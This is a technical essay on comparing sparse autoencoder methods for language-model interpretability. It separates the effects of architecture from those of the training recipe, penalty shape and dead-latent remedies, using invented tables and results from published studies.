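*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) expresses the accuracy of an image classifier as a function of its architecture, its training procedure and measurement noise. We can similarly write $f(A, R)$ for the score of an SAE with architecture $A$ and training recipe $R$, holding the model, layer, width and L0 fixed and ignoring noise for now. Suppose the old method is $(A_1, R_1)$ and the new one is $(A_2, R_2)$.

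A **package comparison** measures the difference between the two complete methods:

$$f(A_2, R_2) - f(A_1, R_1)$$

A **component effect** is the change in the score when one part changes and the rest stays fixed. The architecture has one component effect under each recipe:

$$f(A_2, R_1) - f(A_1, R_1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(A_2, R_2) - f(A_1, R_2)$$

The **interaction** is the second of these minus the first. If it is zero, the new architecture helps by the same amount under either recipe.

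A package comparison is **confounded** as a test of the architecture, because the recipe also changes and can affect the score. There are two ways to split the package difference into an architecture effect and a recipe effect. We can change the architecture first, which measures its effect under the old recipe, or second, which measures its effect under the new one. The two estimates agree only if the interaction between architecture and recipe is zero.

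### Two invented examples

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the unexplained variance (one minus the variance explained, so lower is better) of four SAEs at the same width and L0.

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| TopK | 0.27 | 0.20 |

A typical paper would compare the ReLU SAE under the old recipe with the TopK SAE under the new one, and report a 0.10 reduction in unexplained variance. Changing only the activation function lowers unexplained variance by 0.03 under the old recipe and 0.02 under the new one, or 0.025 on average. Changing only the recipe lowers it by 0.08 for ReLU and 0.07 for TopK, or 0.075 on average. The recipe therefore accounts for three quarters of the reduction. The interaction is only 0.01 in size, so the order of the changes hardly affects the split.

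Now change the two cells that the paper did not report:

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| TopK | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The published comparison would still be 0.30 against 0.20, but TopK is now better by 0.06 under the old recipe and worse by 0.02 under the new one. TopK's average advantage is 0.02, which differs from its effect under either recipe. The interaction is 0.08, larger than the activation function's effect under either recipe. The best of the four SAEs combines ReLU with the new recipe, a combination the paper would not have trained.

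Telling these two situations apart requires training the missing SAEs. More random seeds or a larger test set would not help, because the two reported SAEs have the same scores in both situations. Researchers have trained all the combinations for SAEs on models that play board games. The same approach extends to more than two components, although each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations.

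### The precedent in image recognition

Image recognition had this problem before SAEs did. ResNets, a family of image classifiers from 2015, became the usual baseline for newer designs. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) complained that researchers sometimes compared new architectures using modern training with old ones using dated training. They started from a 200-layer ResNet with an accuracy of 79.0% on ImageNet, a standard test. Better training alone raised this to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture then raised it to 83.4%, so training produced almost three quarters of the gain. Wightman and colleagues retrained the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, and raised its accuracy from 75.3% with the original recipe to 80.4%. DeiT-S, a newer transformer of about the same size, originally scored 79.8%, which was 3.7 percentage points above the 76.1% of the standard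 ResNet-50 in the PyTorch software library. When Wightman and colleagues tuned a recipe of equal length for each network, DeiT-S scored 80.4% and ResNet-50 scored 79.9%, a gap of 0.5 points.

They also trained each network with the other one's recipe, which gives a real 2-by-2 table:

| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

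Each network wins under its own recipe, as in the second invented example, but this reversal is uncertain. Across 100 random seeds, ResNet-50 averaged 79.7% with its own recipe, so the run in the table was slightly above average, and ResNet-50's true lead over DeiT-S under that recipe may be close to zero. On a second set of test images, DeiT-S was ahead under both recipes. The interaction between network and recipe on the main test is much clearer than the reversal. Switching from the ResNet-50 recipe to the DeiT-S recipe lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 points and raises DeiT-S's by 0.8, while the standard deviation between seeds was only about 0.1 points for ResNet-50.

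Parts of a recipe can also interact. Bello and colleagues reduced weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small to prevent overfitting. This lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.0 point when the network had no other protection against overfitting, but raised it by 0.5 points when three other protections were in place. The effect of an SAE's learning rate or initialisation could likewise depend on the rest of its recipe.

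### Three ways to set up a comparison

The simplest design gives **each method its own recipe**, often by using SAEs that other groups have already trained. It shows which package of method and recipe works better as it stands. But it puts an older method at a disadvantage if training recipes have improved since, and it can penalise a package whose developers chose its settings for a different model.

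In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared their method, BeFOND, with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. BeFOND has no encoder and instead finds the active latents through repeated updates. On Gemma 2 2B, with 524,288 latents, it reached a single-latent sparse probing accuracy of 0.789, against 0.774 for Gemma Scope, despite training on 50 million tokens compared with Gemma Scope's 8 billion.

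BeFOND's smaller token budget makes its lead over Gemma Scope more impressive as a result for the architecture and training recipe together. But BeFOND also used whitened activations, which are rescaled so that every direction has the same variance, while the Gemma Scope SAEs kept their original preprocessing. That comparison alone can't show how much BeFOND's repeated updates contributed. Vafaii and colleagues also trained a Matryoshka SAE on the same whitened activations with the same token budget, and it only matched Gemma Scope's 0.774. Whitening is therefore less likely to explain BeFOND's lead, although it could still help BeFOND more than it helps a Matryoshka SAE.

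The second design trains **every method with the same recipe**. This measures the architecture's component effect, but only under that recipe. In the second invented example, TopK wins under the old recipe and ReLU wins under the new one. The methods also can't share every setting, since a TopK SAE has no L1 coefficient and a ReLU SAE has no $k$.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used this design to test how well several kinds of SAE separate known concepts, such as the tense and sentiment of a sentence. They trained their ReLU, TopK and SpADE SAEs with the same optimiser settings for 10,000 steps. (SpADE activates latents according to the distance between the input and a set of learned points.) On Gemma 2 2B, SpADE needed more memory than the others, so they cut its batch size from 128 sequences to 64, which halved the amount of data it was trained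 on. They tried doubling its number of steps to compensate, but the loss fell very little, so they went back to 10,000.

The halved batch is probably a smaller problem than sparsity, which differed greatly between SAEs trained with the common settings. On Gemma 2 2B, the ReLU SAE had about half its latents active on an average input and explained 98.7% of the variance, while the TopK SAE had 0.6% active and explained 78.1%. Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE architecture significantly affects how well an SAE identifies concepts. But the roughly 80-fold difference in sparsity could account for much of the difference in how well their ReLU and TopK SAEs did so.

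Mueller and colleagues deliberately made an exception to the common set-up for a fourth method, the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between pairs of activations. It used the model's last layer, while the other SAEs used a middle one. The authors acknowledge that this is a confound. Using the last layer for all the methods would have removed it, but in pilot experiments the other architectures tended to do worse there.

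The third design uses **separate tuning for each method**. It compares each architecture under the best recipe for it:

$$f(A_2, R^*(A_2)) - f(A_1, R^*(A_1)), \qquad R^*(A) = \arg\max_R f(A, R)$$

(For an error, where lower is better, the best recipe is the one that minimises $f$.) Comparing architectures under their best recipes shows which can achieve more. Wightman and colleagues consider this the ideal comparison, but point out that nobody has the time and computing power to find the best recipe for every architecture. In practice, the result depends on how hard the researchers searched for a good recipe for each method, and they usually know their own method best.

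Researchers can search one method's settings less thoroughly than another's without meaning to favor either. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss an experiment in which SAEs trained on text from one narrow task outperformed SAEs trained on general text. The general SAEs took more compute to train, so the researchers tried fewer settings for them. Shi and colleagues therefore consider the comparison partly confounded.

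The range of the search matters too. Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate and penalty separately for each baseline, which makes their comparison closer to this third design than to the other two. For Gated SAEs they tried three learning rates, and the highest, 0.0001, was a third of the rate Rajamanoharan and colleagues used in the Gated paper. The Gated paper used other models and much smaller batches, so this difference doesn't prove that the range was too low, but a reader can't rule that out without knowing whether the best Gated run used the highest of the three rates.

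Comparing separately tuned variants can also test one part of a training recipe. BeFOND adjusts its weights with natural gradients, which measure the size of an update by how much it changes the model's probability distribution. On synthetic data with known features, Vafaii and colleagues compared the full method with separately tuned variants that used ordinary gradients. The full method recovered the features better and needed fewer updates to the decoder. If the variants had used the full method's learning rate, they might have failed only because that rate didn't suit them.

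Applied to the two invented examples, the three designs give these results:

| Design | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Each method with its own recipe | TopK better by 0.10 | TopK better by 0.10 |
| Old recipe for both | TopK better by 0.03 | TopK better by 0.06 |
| New recipe for both | TopK better by 0.02 | ReLU better by 0.02 |
| Best available recipe for each | TopK better by 0.02 | ReLU better by 0.02 |

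### The case for comparing packages

It still makes sense to compare whole packages of architecture and recipe. People who use SAEs adopt both together when they download a trained SAE or run an existing training script, so they want to know which package works best. Some parts of a recipe also fit only one architecture. The Gated SAE's extra reconstruction loss needs a gate, and JumpReLU's gradient window needs a threshold. Crossing two architectures with two recipes can therefore produce combinations that make no sense or fail to train. Wightman and colleagues, for example, had difficulty getting ResNet-50 to converge when they combined their new loss with SGD, the usual optimiser for such networks.

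These are good arguments for making claims about packages, but they don't support a claim about the activation function. The difference matters because later researchers often adopt the activation function without the rest, as with the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs in the previous section that had no auxiliary loss. In the first invented example, someone who switches to TopK but keeps the old recipe gets 0.03 of the advertised 0.10, while someone who keeps ReLU and adopts the new recipe gets 0.08.

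There are also fewer inseparable parts than the objection suggests. Even if we treat an activation function and the loss terms it requires as a single component, two SAEs can still share the training data, input scaling, batch size, learning-rate schedule and much of the initialisation, or these can be tuned separately for each SAE.

### Gated against TopK

Readers sometimes have to combine results from separate papers, and this is harder still. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that Gated SAEs beat ReLU SAEs, and Gao and colleagues showed that TopK SAEs do. Shi and colleagues point out that these comparisons differ in how they match width, how they measure fidelity and how they deal with dead latents. The two papers themselves give the details:

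| | Gated paper | TopK paper |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the ReLU baseline | 50% more latents than the Gated SAE, to equalise compute | Same as the TopK SAE |
| Main measure of fidelity | Loss recovered | Normalised error, and the model's loss with the SAE in place |
| Remedy for dead latents | Resampling for both methods | Auxiliary loss for TopK; resampling for the baselines on GPT-2 small, a gradual penalty warm-up on GPT-4 |
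| Dead latents in the ReLU baseline | From almost none to more than 99%, depending on the run | Few |

The last row covers the conflict over dead latents that Shi and colleagues mention. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called the death of latents unpredictable, and their results for ReLU SAEs on Gemma 7B support this. At layer 20 of the residual stream, a run with a penalty coefficient of 0.00004 kept 99.9% of its latents alive, while a run with a coefficient of 0.00003 and the same learning rate kept only 36%. Both had a nominal width of 196,608, so the second had only about 70,000 working latents. Equal compute on paper therefore didn't guarantee that the ReLU baseline had the larger dictionary it was supposed to have. If Gao and colleagues' ReLU baselines had fewer dead latents, then "better than ReLU" is a harder test in their paper than in the Gated paper.

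Gao and colleagues also compared TopK with Gated directly. At a width of 32,768, the two had similar normalised errors. At a width of 131,072, TopK did better when they measured the model's loss with the SAE in place. The ranking could therefore depend on the metric, the width or both, and Shi and colleagues describe it as "protocol-dependent".

Shi and colleagues identify a similar gap in the evidence on end-to-end training, which trains an SAE to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Like the Gated SAE, an SAE trained this way needs roughly half as many active latents as a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. An SAE with both improvements would need about a quarter as many if they were independent, but still about half if they correct the same fault by different means. Shi and colleagues found no matched comparison of the two methods and no test of them combined.

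## Separating the activation function from the sparsity penalty

Many SAE variants are designed to correct the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Either a new activation function or a new penalty can correct it. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs differ from the original SAE in both, so we can't tell from their lower error curves which change was responsible.

### Shrinkage in one latent

Suppose an SAE has a single latent and must represent a feature of strength 1. If the latent's activation is $f$, the loss is

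$$(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The slope of this loss, $-2(1 - f) + \lambda$, is zero at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. For a feature of strength $a$, the loss is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak activations lose a larger share. With $\lambda = 1$, an activation of 3 loses a sixth of its strength and an activation of 1 loses half.

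Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure the overall shrinkage of a trained SAE with the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

Dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ gives the lowest squared error that rescaling alone can achieve. A $\gamma$ of 1 means no overall shrinkage, and in the one-latent example with $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. The table gives their results for one attention layer of Gemma 7B, where at least 93% of the latents stayed alive in every run.

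| SAE | L0 | Loss recovered | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.4 | 69.9% | 0.72 |
| ReLU | 26.4 | 78.1% | 0.78 |
| ReLU | 54.6 | 85.4% | 0.85 |
| Gated | 8.9 | 82.3% | 1.02 |
| Gated | 16.4 | 85.5% | 1.01 |
| Gated | 38.7 | 88.7% | 1.02 |

As the formula predicts, the ReLU SAEs shrink more as the penalty rises and L0 falls. The Gated SAEs hardly shrink. The Gated SAE with an L0 of 16.4 recovers as much of the loss as the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 54.6. But the two kinds of SAE also learned different weights, so shrinkage may explain only part of the gap.

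### Two ways to remove it

The Gated SAE keeps an L1 penalty but applies it only to the gate, which decides whether a latent is on. In the one-latent example, let $g$ be the gate's pre-activation (assumed positive) and $m$ the magnitude that the latent outputs. The three-part loss becomes

$$(1 - m)^2 + \lambda g + (1 - g)^2$$

The best values are $m = 1$ and $g = 1 - \lambda/2$. The penalty still shrinks the gate's pre-activation, but this does no harm because the output depends only on the pre-activation's sign. Without the third term, the penalty would be the only thing training the gate and would close it.

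Penalising the number of open gates would be more direct, but it requires an estimated gradient, as in the later JumpReLU recipe.

The other way to remove shrinkage is to keep the ReLU and choose a penalty that is nearly flat for strong activations. One option is $\lambda f^p$ with $p$ below 1. Another is $(A/B)\tanh(Bf)$, which starts with the same slope as an L1 penalty of strength $A$ and levels off at $A/B$. The table shows where a single latent settles under each method, with $\lambda = 1$, $p = 0.2$, $A = 1$ and $B = 4$.

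| Activation function and penalty | Feature of strength 1 | Feature of strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, L1 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| ReLU, power of 0.2 | 0.89 | 2.96 |
| ReLU, tanh | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Gated, L1 on the gate | 1.00 | 3.00 |

If an SAE doesn't shrink its activations, either its activation function or its sparsity penalty could be the reason. The L1 and power penalties also have different effects on weak features. With the same $\lambda$, a feature of strength 0.9 gets an activation of 0.4 under the L1 penalty and none under the power penalty. Equal coefficients therefore don't mean equal pressure towards sparsity, so researchers have to compare penalties at equal L0.

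### The Gated SAE's own tests

Rajamanoharan and colleagues warned that Gated and ReLU SAEs differ in so many ways that it is easy to credit the wrong difference. They ran an ablation study on the MLP neurons of a one-layer language model, changing one part of the Gated SAE at a time, and plotted loss recovered against L0.

- **Letting the extra reconstruction term train the decoder** lowered performance. They took this as evidence that the L1 penalty should affect only the parameters that detect features.
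- **Removing the learned factor** that rescales the gate's weights into the magnitude's weights caused a slight drop. With the factor gone, the two sets of pre-activations can differ only by a constant shift. In the one-latent example a shift is all that is needed, since the L1 penalty subtracts a constant, which may be why the drop was small.
- **Untying the two sets of weights** made performance slightly worse, although the untied encoder can compute more functions than the tied one.

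This study helps explain which details of the Gated recipe matter. But every SAE in it had a gate with an L1 penalty on the gate, so the study can't separate the effect of the gate from the effect of changing what the penalty acts on.

A second experiment, on the same small model, comes closer to separating the two. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took trained ReLU SAEs, froze all their weights, and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's magnitude. The result has the same architecture as a Gated SAE of equal width, but its encoder and decoder directions come from ordinary L1 training. The correction removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to a Gated SAE trained from scratch, so most of the gain came from learning better directions during training.

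To find out whether the better directions were in the encoder or the decoder, Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept each trained dictionary but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a much stronger search algorithm for choosing the active latents. Gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most sparsity levels. But the best ReLU dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. ReLU dictionaries trained at a high L0 often beat those trained at a low L0, even when gradient pursuit could use only ten latents.

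One interpretation is that a ReLU SAE needs a strong L1 penalty to keep the number of active latents low, but that this penalty makes it learn worse decoder directions. The Gated SAE avoids much of this tradeoff. The evidence is weaker than it looks because L0 counts even tiny activations, and ReLU SAEs have many of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning those activations after training might close some of the gap. Pruning would change only the activation function, by adding a threshold, and would be easy to test.

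### Changing both parts in chess and Othello

None of these experiments trained a ReLU SAE with a penalty that causes less shrinkage. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained one in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*. They studied two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. Both models are given only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that they represent the board internally. The researchers could therefore list features that an SAE ought to find, such as "there is a knight on f3". Their lists of piece and square combinations had 768 entries for chess and 128 for Othello.

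To compute their main score, **coverage**, they find the latent with the highest F1 score for each property on the list, then average those F1 scores over all properties. F1 combines precision (how often the property holds when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the property holds). A second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the latents with a precision of at least 0.95 together recover the whole board.

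They trained ReLU and Gated SAEs, each with a constant L1 penalty and with a method they call **p-annealing**. At training step $s$, the annealed penalty for a ReLU SAE is

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i^{\,p_s}$$

The exponent $p_s$ stays at 1 for the first 10,000 of about 36,600 steps, then falls steadily to 0.2. As it falls, the method adjusts $\lambda_s$ using recent batches so that the penalty doesn't abruptly strengthen or weaken. For Gated SAEs, the same penalty acts on the gate's positive pre-activations.

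Starting at $p = 0.2$ would be simpler, but Karvonen and colleagues found in early experiments that training got stuck. The one-latent example shows how this can happen. With $p = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the loss has a minimum at 0.89 and another at zero, because the slope of $f^{0.2}$ is infinite there. A latent that starts near zero stays off, even though switching on would lower the loss. With an L1 penalty, the loss has only one minimum, so annealing lets the latents reach roughly the right values before the penalty changes shape.

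All four kinds of SAE had the same learning rate, batch size and budget of 300 million tokens, and the researchers tried a range of penalty coefficients. These were the results:

| | Constant L1 | p-annealing |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | The baseline | Consistently better than the baseline; coverage comparable to Gated with constant L1 |
| Gated | Better coverage than the baseline; in some cases higher loss recovered than ReLU with p-annealing | Trained, but with no separate finding stated |

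p-annealing also reduced shrinkage about as much as the Gated SAE did. A ReLU SAE can therefore reach roughly the coverage of a Gated SAE through a change of penalty alone, without the 50% extra compute. This is good evidence against treating the gate as necessary for the improvement.

Restoring the size of the activations also can't explain the coverage gain by itself. Karvonen and colleagues count a latent as on when it exceeds some fraction of its own maximum, so multiplying all its activations by a constant leaves the score unchanged. The annealed SAEs must have learned latents that fire on better-chosen positions. This agrees with the Gated paper's finding that correcting magnitudes alone achieves little.

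The experiment doesn't show how the two changes interact. An SAE with both the gate and the annealed penalty should do better than an SAE with either one if the changes correct different faults, and about as well if they correct the same fault. The researchers describe no separate result for the SAE with both, which is in the bottom right of the table. They are also not fully consistent about the ReLU SAE with p-annealing. They call its coverage comparable to that of Gated SAEs, but elsewhere write that it resembles Gated SAEs on the older measures and shows "clear improvements" on the new ones.

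The rows of the table differ in more than the activation function, too. A Gated SAE needs its extra reconstruction term, and its L1 penalty leaves the magnitudes alone even when the exponent is constant. There may be a further difference in the main error term. Karvonen and colleagues write it as the length of the error vector for ReLU SAEs but as the squared length for Gated SAEs. If training followed these formulas, shrinkage worked differently in the two rows. Suppose one latent represents a feature of strength 1 and the rest of the SAE leaves an error of length $r$ in other directions. With the unsquared error, the ReLU latent minimises

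$$\sqrt{(1 - f)^2 + r^2} + \lambda f$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1 and the latent stays on, its activation then falls short of 1 by $\lambda r / \sqrt{1 - \lambda^2}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the shortfall is 0.58 when $r = 1$ but only 0.06 when $r = 0.1$. With a squared error, it would be 0.25 in both cases. The two SAEs in the ReLU row have the same error term, so comparing them avoids this problem. This comparison therefore gives the experiment's cleanest measure of a single component's effect, in this case the penalty's.

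Even the best SAEs reached a coverage of only 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello, while linear probes, which are classifiers trained directly on the labels, reached 0.98 and 0.99. The ranking may not carry over to language, since ordinary text lacks the short, fixed list of features that a board has.

### A replication that favoured the baseline

In the June 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Conerly and colleagues compared Anthropic's standard ReLU SAE with their own versions of TopK and Gated. The ReLU baseline was clearly better tuned. Anthropic's interpretability team had been improving its recipe since 2023, and in April 2024 Conerly and colleagues described a version with fewer than 1% dead latents and a learning rate and training length chosen from scaling experiments. The team had put less work into TopK and Gated, and its TopK SAE lacked the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues used against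 dead latents.

Both new methods still had much lower error at a given L0, and they performed similarly to each other. The confound probably made the gain look smaller than it was. For example, suppose a well-tuned ReLU SAE has an error of 0.30, a roughly tuned TopK SAE has 0.25, and better tuning would lower the TopK error to 0.22. The comparison would then show an advantage of 0.05 when the real one is 0.08.

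This argument requires the baseline to be close to its best, which is less certain than the amount of work on it suggests. The team had tuned it to lower the training loss, which includes the L1 penalty, but the June comparison used error and L0. In some cases described in the April update, training half as many latents for twice as long changed the error and the L1 term by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%. A ReLU recipe tuned for low L0 might therefore have narrowed the gap.

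Another difference was that the TopK SAE kept each decoder direction at length one, while the Gated SAE allowed any length, as the standard recipe did. With no constraint on length, and with the extra reconstruction term using a frozen copy of the decoder as in the original paper, the Gated SAE's decoder directions kept getting shorter during training and the factor that scales up the magnitudes kept growing. Conerly and colleagues fixed this by letting the extra term train the decoder.

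The likely cause is a version of the L1 loophole. In the standard recipe the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction, so shortening the direction lowers the penalty. A larger magnitude factor then restores the main reconstruction. The extra term gets worse, but it uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it passes no gradient that would counteract the shortening. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had fixed the decoder lengths, which closes this loophole, and in their ablation study freezing the decoder in the extra term helped. Whether freezing helps therefore seems to depend on whether the decoder lengths are fixed. Someone who copied only the frozen decoder into Anthropic's recipe could have concluded that Gated SAEs don't work.

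Lower error would matter little if the latents became harder to interpret, so the team also scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE each came from. They rated how consistent a latent's activating examples were and how complex its concept was, each from 1 to 5, and found no discernible difference between the methods. With so few latents, they could have detected only a large difference. The raters also didn't see the weakest activations, because their pattern would have revealed the method, so the test left out the range in which the SAEs differ most. An earlier blind test in the Gated paper used 342 latents and a scale from 0 to 2. Gated SAEs had an average advantage of 0.13 in that test, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

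### Dense latents and the tanh penalty

The June comparison did find a difference in how often latents fire:

| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

The standard and Gated SAEs have nearly the same L0, but the Gated SAE has about 14 times as many latents that are active on more than one token in a thousand. The TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 also has more of these frequent latents than the standard SAE, even though fewer of its latents are active on an average token.

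The team had seen dense latents before, with the tanh penalty. In the February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues reported that replacing L1 with tanh improved the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin. This changed the penalty, so it is further evidence that a better trade-off doesn't require a new activation function. But the latents were much harder to interpret, which the team traced to latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of inputs. Changing the penalty's two parameters and making small architectural changes didn't help, so the team set the method aside.

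They had no firm explanation. One idea was that L1 keeps latents from activating often because it also penalises activations for being strong, which tanh barely does. In the simplest version of this idea, a strong enough tanh penalty would remove the dense latents, but it did not.

By June, Conerly and colleagues had concluded that the dense latents from the tanh penalty "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least in wide SAEs with low L0. Dense latents had also appeared with TopK and Gated SAEs, and the team described them as a common result of reducing shrinkage. In a TopK SAE with an L0 of 100, dozens of latents fired on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable, but in a wide TopK SAE with an L0 of 20, the densest latents looked acceptable. The team based its conclusion on TopK SAEs and did not retest the tanh penalty.

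Anthropic brought back the tanh penalty in its January 2025 recipe, this time combined with JumpReLU. The February and January SAEs differ in their activation function and much else, so the later adoption doesn't show that the original ReLU version would have been good enough. Still, judging a component by one combination is risky. The team blamed the tanh penalty for a side effect that also appeared with two methods that don't use it.

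### Learning the activation function

Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, let training choose the shape of the activation function. Their method starts from an SAE that someone has already trained, and replaces its activation function with

$$f_i = C_{\text{out}} \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{P(z_i / C_{\text{in}})}{Q(z_i / C_{\text{in}})}\right)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are polynomials of degrees 9 and 8, and $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ are learned scales. All latents share the same function, which adds only 20 parameters. The function starts as an exact copy of the ReLU, or as a close approximation of JumpReLU or TopK. Training then continues for 10,000 steps (about 20 million tokens), updating the function and all the SAE's weights together.

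Yin and colleagues started from ReLU SAEs and, keeping L0 nearly constant, reduced reconstruction error by 3% on GPT-2 small, 75% on Pythia-160m and 69% on Gemma 2 2B. The two large reductions were in SAEs with an L0 of about 500 and 1,270, far above the usual range of 20 to 200. For narrower SAEs on Pythia-160m, the reduction was 25% at an L0 of about 40 and 63% at an L0 of about 336.

These figures compare a finished SAE with one that has had extra training, a new penalty and an auxiliary loss for dead latents. The new penalty pushes L0 towards the starting SAE's value and doesn't charge for the size of activations. To separate these changes from the learned function, Yin and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with the activation function frozen at its starting shape. They did this for one layer of Pythia-160m at a width of 4,096, with these reconstruction errors (multiplied by 100):

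| Starting SAE | Before extra training | Extra training, function frozen | Extra training, function learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (L0 about 122) | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU (L0 about 155) | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK (L0 about 160) | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

The extra training is therefore controlled for, at least in this setting. The extra training accounts for 0.06 of the 0.91 reduction for the ReLU SAE, and Yin and colleagues attribute the other 93% to the trainable activation function.

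That share depends on the penalty, however. In their appendix, Yin and colleagues note that with an L1 penalty of any strength, their method only reproduced the starting SAE's curve of error against L0. Together with the control, this gives the four combinations of activation function and penalty:

| | L1 penalty | Penalty on L0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.60 | 2.54 |
| Learned function | On the same curve as the starting SAE | 1.69 |

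The learned activation function yields almost no improvement with the L1 penalty, and the new penalty yields almost none with a ReLU. Nearly all of the improvement comes from using them together, so it makes little sense to attribute 93% of it to either one. The table's entry for the learned function with L1 is based on a brief remark without figures, so the table is less reliable than the control itself.

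Training length may explain why a ReLU gained little from a better penalty here but a lot in the board-game experiment. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs from scratch for 300 million tokens, lowering the exponent for most of that time. The frozen ReLU had only 20 million tokens to change the directions it had learned under L1. The penalties also differ. For ReLU SAEs, Yin and colleagues count active latents with a smooth function that responds almost only to activations very close to zero, so it doesn't push most latents toward zero. Their control rules out 10,000 extra steps as the main cause of the gain, but a ReLU SAE trained from scratch with a penalty on L0 might have done much better than 2.54.

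The shape of the learned function suggests that the ReLU lacked a jump. Starting from a plain ReLU, training produced a smooth but steep rise just above zero, much like the jump in JumpReLU. The SAEs that already had a jump gained far less from learning the function. In the controlled test, learning it lowered the error by about 2% for JumpReLU and 4% for TopK, beyond the reduction from extra training alone.

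## Dead latents, initialisation, schedules and input outliers

Dead latents reduce a dictionary's effective width, so two SAEs with the same nominal width can have very different numbers of latents in use. The several remedies for dead latents are part of the training recipe. A method that comes with better remedies can therefore outperform another even if its activation function alone would have done worse.

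### Why latents die

A latent learns only from inputs on which it is active. When a ReLU latent is off, a small change to its encoder weights leaves its output at zero, so it gets no gradient. If an update pushes its pre-activation below zero on every input, the latent stays off permanently. An L1 penalty makes this more likely because it lowers the activation of every active latent. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but a latent that is never among the k largest gets no gradient from the main loss either.

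Latents for rare features also learn slowly. Vafaii and colleagues show that because the gradient is averaged over inputs, it is multiplied by the share of inputs on which the feature is active. If there are 16,384 features and a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of its rank, plain gradient descent needs at least 128 times as long to learn the slowest part of the dictionary as the fastest. The Adam optimiser, which most SAE recipes use, lowers this bound to about 11 times in a simplified setting.

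The BeFOND method rescales its updates to compensate for rarity. On synthetic data it recovered the true features better than BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs, and it had no dead latents in a series of tests with increasing overlap between features. Another test gave each SAE exactly as many latents as there were features, so each dead latent left at least one feature without a latent of its own. How well a baseline revives dead latents therefore limits its score in that test, whatever its activation function. Keeping latents alive probably doesn't explain all of BeFOND's lead, because removing the interactions between its overlapping latents also reduced recovery.

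Dead latents can substantially increase an SAE's error. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in a TopK SAE with about 2 million latents when they used no remedy. Their fitted formula for SAEs on GPT-4 gives a rough estimate of the effect. With 32 active latents, it predicts a normalised error of about 0.34 at a width of 2.1 million and 0.40 at a tenth of that width. If an SAE with 90% dead latents behaves like one a tenth as wide, its error is 19% higher even though the activation function is the same.

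Widening an SAE doesn't necessarily add many working latents. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained standard SAEs without an auxiliary loss on a late layer of the language model Qwen3-8B. Tripling the width from about 16,000 to 49,000 latents raised the share of dead latents from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the number of working latents rose only from about 3,700 to 5,200.

### How the remedies work

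**Resampling** restarts dead latents at intervals. Bricken and colleagues first found latents that had not activated for many training steps. They then picked inputs at random, favouring those that the SAE reconstructed badly, and pointed each dead latent's decoder direction at one of them. They gave the encoder weights the same direction, at a fifth of the average length among living latents, so that the restarted latent would activate only weakly at first. Finally, they set the encoder bias to zero and reset the optimiser's state for the changed weights.

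**Ghost gradients**, which Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic introduced in January 2024, act continuously. A second forward pass runs only the dead latents, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU so that they all produce some output. An extra loss compares this output, after rescaling, with the main SAE's reconstruction error. Its gradients push the dead latents towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct.

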